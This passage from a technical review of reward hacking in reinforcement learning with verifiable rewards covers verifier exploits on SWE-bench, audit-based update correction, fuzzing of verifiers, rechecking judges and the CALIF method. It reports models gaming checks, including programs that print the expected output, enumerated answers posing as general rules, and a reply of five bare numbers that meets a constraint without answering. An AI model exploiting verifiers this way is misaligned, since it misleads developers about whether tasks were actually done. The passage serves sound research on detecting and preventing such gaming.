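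Pass rates from many models don't remove the difficulty. Rajan collected results from 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The submitted systems' pass rates were 28.6 points higher on the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap reflects which tasks are easy to pass at all, rather than systems exploiting the same weak tests, because the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 produced any passing patch, right or wrong. When Rajan pooled three attacks on each task, a modest difference remained that ease of passing could not explain.

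### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, a four-step method for checking some accepted answers against the intended standard and using the results to change the update.

1. Choose accepted answers at random, each with a known probability ρ, and have a trusted auditor mark them right or wrong.
2. Estimate h, the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make accepted errors more likely. Each error that the audit finds contributes its own direction s_i, divided by ρ to stand in for the errors that nobody checked. With ρ at 25%, each error counts four times.
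3. Remove the part of h that would also change the pass rate. If g is the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, the remainder is v = h − [(g·h)/|g|²] g.
4. Subtract a multiple of v from the ordinary update.

The third step protects correct answers. When the verifier accepts every correct answer, the pass rate is the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are accepted errors. If the correction lowers accepted errors without changing the pass rate, correct answers must rise by the same amount. Suppose the ordinary update would raise the pass rate by two points, entirely through accepted errors, and the correction moves three points from accepted errors to correct answers. Accepted errors then fall by one point, correct answers rise by three, and the pass rate still rises by two.

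They tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where GRPO alone had lowered true accuracy from 30.5% to 2.2%. The table shows results after the same 20 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Share of accepted answers audited | True accuracy | Accepted errors | True accuracy without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% |

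Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run instead of 293 and kept nearly all of the benefit. Step 3 didn't improve the final result (last column), but it did speed up learning. With every accepted answer audited, accuracy on a separate set of problems after five steps was 85.0% with step 3 and 65.6% without it.

The correction can also restore contrast between answers in a group, because an audit may find that some are wrong even though all eight passed. In this experiment, the correction could have an effect even when GRPO made no update.

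The comparison does not test the simpler option of giving each error found in the same audits a reward of zero and training as usual, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the labels. The task was also small, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million rollouts. If half of those passed, auditing a quarter of the passes would take over 660,000 checks. Auditing 1% would take about 26,500, but each error found would then count 100 times, making the estimated direction much noisier. At that scale the auditor would probably have to be another program or model, and the guarantee does not cover an auditor that makes systematic mistakes.

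Choosing audits at random also matters. In a simulation with a small neural network, the researchers instead audited a fixed list of answers, and errors stayed common when the list covered only a small share of the accepted errors.

### Attacking the verifier before training

Some errors are easier to remove before the run begins. Software engineers find bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic, software tool calls and short programs. For simple tasks, the fuzzer generated answers with known faults, such as contradictory conclusions, duplicate fields or programs that print the expected output instead of returning it. A deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter one then judged the same answers.

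The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. Ray wrote the bugs, the attacks and the strict verifiers, so these rates are weak evidence about verifiers in use. The results of the repairs are more useful. The arithmetic verifier had accepted the first number anywhere in an answer. Requiring a marked final answer cut its false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. A check for contradictory answers, added between those two repairs, made no difference, though it might have if added first. For programs, ignoring printed output cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests cut it to zero.

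The results on existing software were less dramatic. The popular checker math-verify accepted ten of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, which some developers would allow. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third program, which checks the format of tool calls, also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of the 80 it received. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the verifier can also accept correct answers.

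Fuzzing takes little compute, since Ray's experiments ran on an ordinary computer without a GPU. It tests for systematic false positives, but only the kinds someone thought to try. Sampling the untrained model, as Zhang did, finds errors the policy actually makes, so the two methods complement each other. Neither can find a trick that only a later policy would use.

Repairing a verifier takes as much care as attacking it. When Rajan removed the reference fix from the attacking model's instructions, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix, so counting every passing attack as an error would have exaggerated the problem. Using a language model to assess repairs was also unreliable. Its claims that new tests blocked particular wrong patches were wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. Of the seven hackable tasks it labeled as repaired, only one was.

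Gupta and Joshi report a much better figure for the same kind of repair, nine of 11 tasks for $3.60, apparently from an earlier version of Rajan's paper. The later result is more reliable because it comes from running every test. Repairs do work when they are kept or discarded based on execution results. For 290 of 324 wrong patches in one coding agent's training data, Rajan obtained a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. However, each test rejects one known patch, and a different wrong patch might still pass.

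### Second verifiers and hardened judges

Answer checkers need a different remedy, because most of their mistakes are rejections of correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the rule-based checker and have a small language model recheck the answers it rejects. They had found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers were correct. This is not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected. Two larger models had to agree on each case, and a manual check of 200 cases found one mistake.

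These rejections also create silent groups. Early in one run, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout for 50% of problems, while the larger models found none for 35%. In the 15% where they differed, the policy had solved the problem but got no credit. Gupta and Joshi report that the second verifier raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step.

A second check of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't remove false positives and may add some. Xu and colleagues' verifier has no published false-positive rate, according to the survey. Cai and colleagues measured two verifiers on MATH-500, a rule-based checker and a language-model judge. The rule-based checker alone had a J of 0.90. If the judge reviewed the checker's rejections, and their errors were independent, the false-negative rate would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but the false-positive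 rate would rise from zero to 33.6% and J would drop to 0.65.

A verifier that is more accurate on a test of verifiers may also improve training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi mention one that was far more accurate than math-verify at classifying answers but raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

Li, Wu and Liu took an overly lenient judge and trained it further on inputs that fooled it, which cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. This is one of the few defences that researchers have tested during reinforcement learning against false positives that a policy had learned to exploit. But they tested only one pairing of policy and judge, and new attacks still worked.

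Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make similar mistakes. In one study from the survey, a panel of nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss from shared mistakes.

Outside checks are especially valuable when the reward comes from majority votes. In one experiment, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the training problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, the majority answer counted only if a formal proof checker confirmed it. Across nine benchmarks, three models trained this way did about as well on average as when trained with the true answers (35.40 versus 35.56 in one comparison).

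### Checks that target what the verifier ignores

The renaming check that Helff and colleagues used on their train puzzles requires only one more run of the checking program, not a second model. It also catches lists that a reader might mistake for general rules. One GPT-5 answer looked like a general rule about which cars a train carries, but it only named particular cars one after another.

Developers should apply the check to hard problems as well as easy ones, because 458 of the 498 shortcuts found across all the models came from the harder half of the puzzles. The check suits answers that contain a general rule or program. A bare number such as 24 contains no rule to test on another problem, so testing the reasoning behind it would take a new problem and a new rollout. The evidence comes from one set of puzzles, and the training experiment used a single 7-billion-parameter model.

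In other tasks the verifier is accurate but checks only part of what the user wants. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with constraints that a program can check. One prompt required exactly five numbers in the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the constraint but didn't answer the question. Language-model judges gave this reply 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint.

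The CALIF method adds a bonus for answers that would be plausible replies to the request without its constraints. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. A frozen copy of the model then computes each answer's per-token likelihood as a reply to the request without constraints. These two values are the lower and upper limits. During training, a rollout below the lower limit gets only the verifier's reward. One between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies any constraint, and one above the upper limit gets nothing. The upper limit is necessary because, without it, rewarding likelihood led the policy to repeat phrases.

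The table gives averages over five model settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol judging the quality of the answers.

| | Constraint score (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but kept only about 43% of the gain on constraints. Some of the lost gain probably mattered little, since it would have included replies like the five numbers. On three benchmarks that graded answers more broadly, models trained with CALIF beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with ordinary RLVR did so in 14.

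The method uses no correctness labels during training, but the theorem still applies to it. It relies on an assumption about the task, namely that the starting model already answers the request well. It would therefore offer much less protection on problems that the starting model can't solve, where a plausible answer is often wrong. It needs at most one extra pass through the frozen model for each rollout.

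### What a run should report

Gupta and Joshi found that most remedies had been tested against only one kind of error, and that few papers describe their verifier well enough for anyone to reproduce its mistakes. Their proposed protocol starts with the verifier's exact version and settings, and its error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

Measuring those rates requires auditing random samples of both accepted and rejected rollouts. Suppose 800 of 1,000 rollouts pass, and we estimate from audits that 5% of the accepted ones are wrong and 10% of the rejected ones are correct. The verifier then accepts 40 of the 220 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 18%, and rejects 20 of the 780 correct ones, a false-negative rate of 2.6%, so J is about 0.79. Estimating a hacked share of 5% to within two percentage points requires roughly 450 audits. If we find no errors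 in 100 audits, the true share could still be about 3%.

The protocol also includes measuring a true reward alongside the training reward, at the best and final checkpoints. The true reward could come from a stricter test suite, a renaming check or human marking, applied regularly to a sample of rollouts. If the training reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off, the developer can stop the run. The developer has to keep this check out of the training reward, or the policy may learn to exploit it too.

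The list also includes reporting pass@k beside pass@1, testing on problems newer than the model's training data, and running comparisons with random or format-only rewards. Results should also cover more than one model family. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

Several of the field's central results rest on a single random seed, which can be misleading. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, runs with identical settings ended with hacked shares from 2% to 56%.
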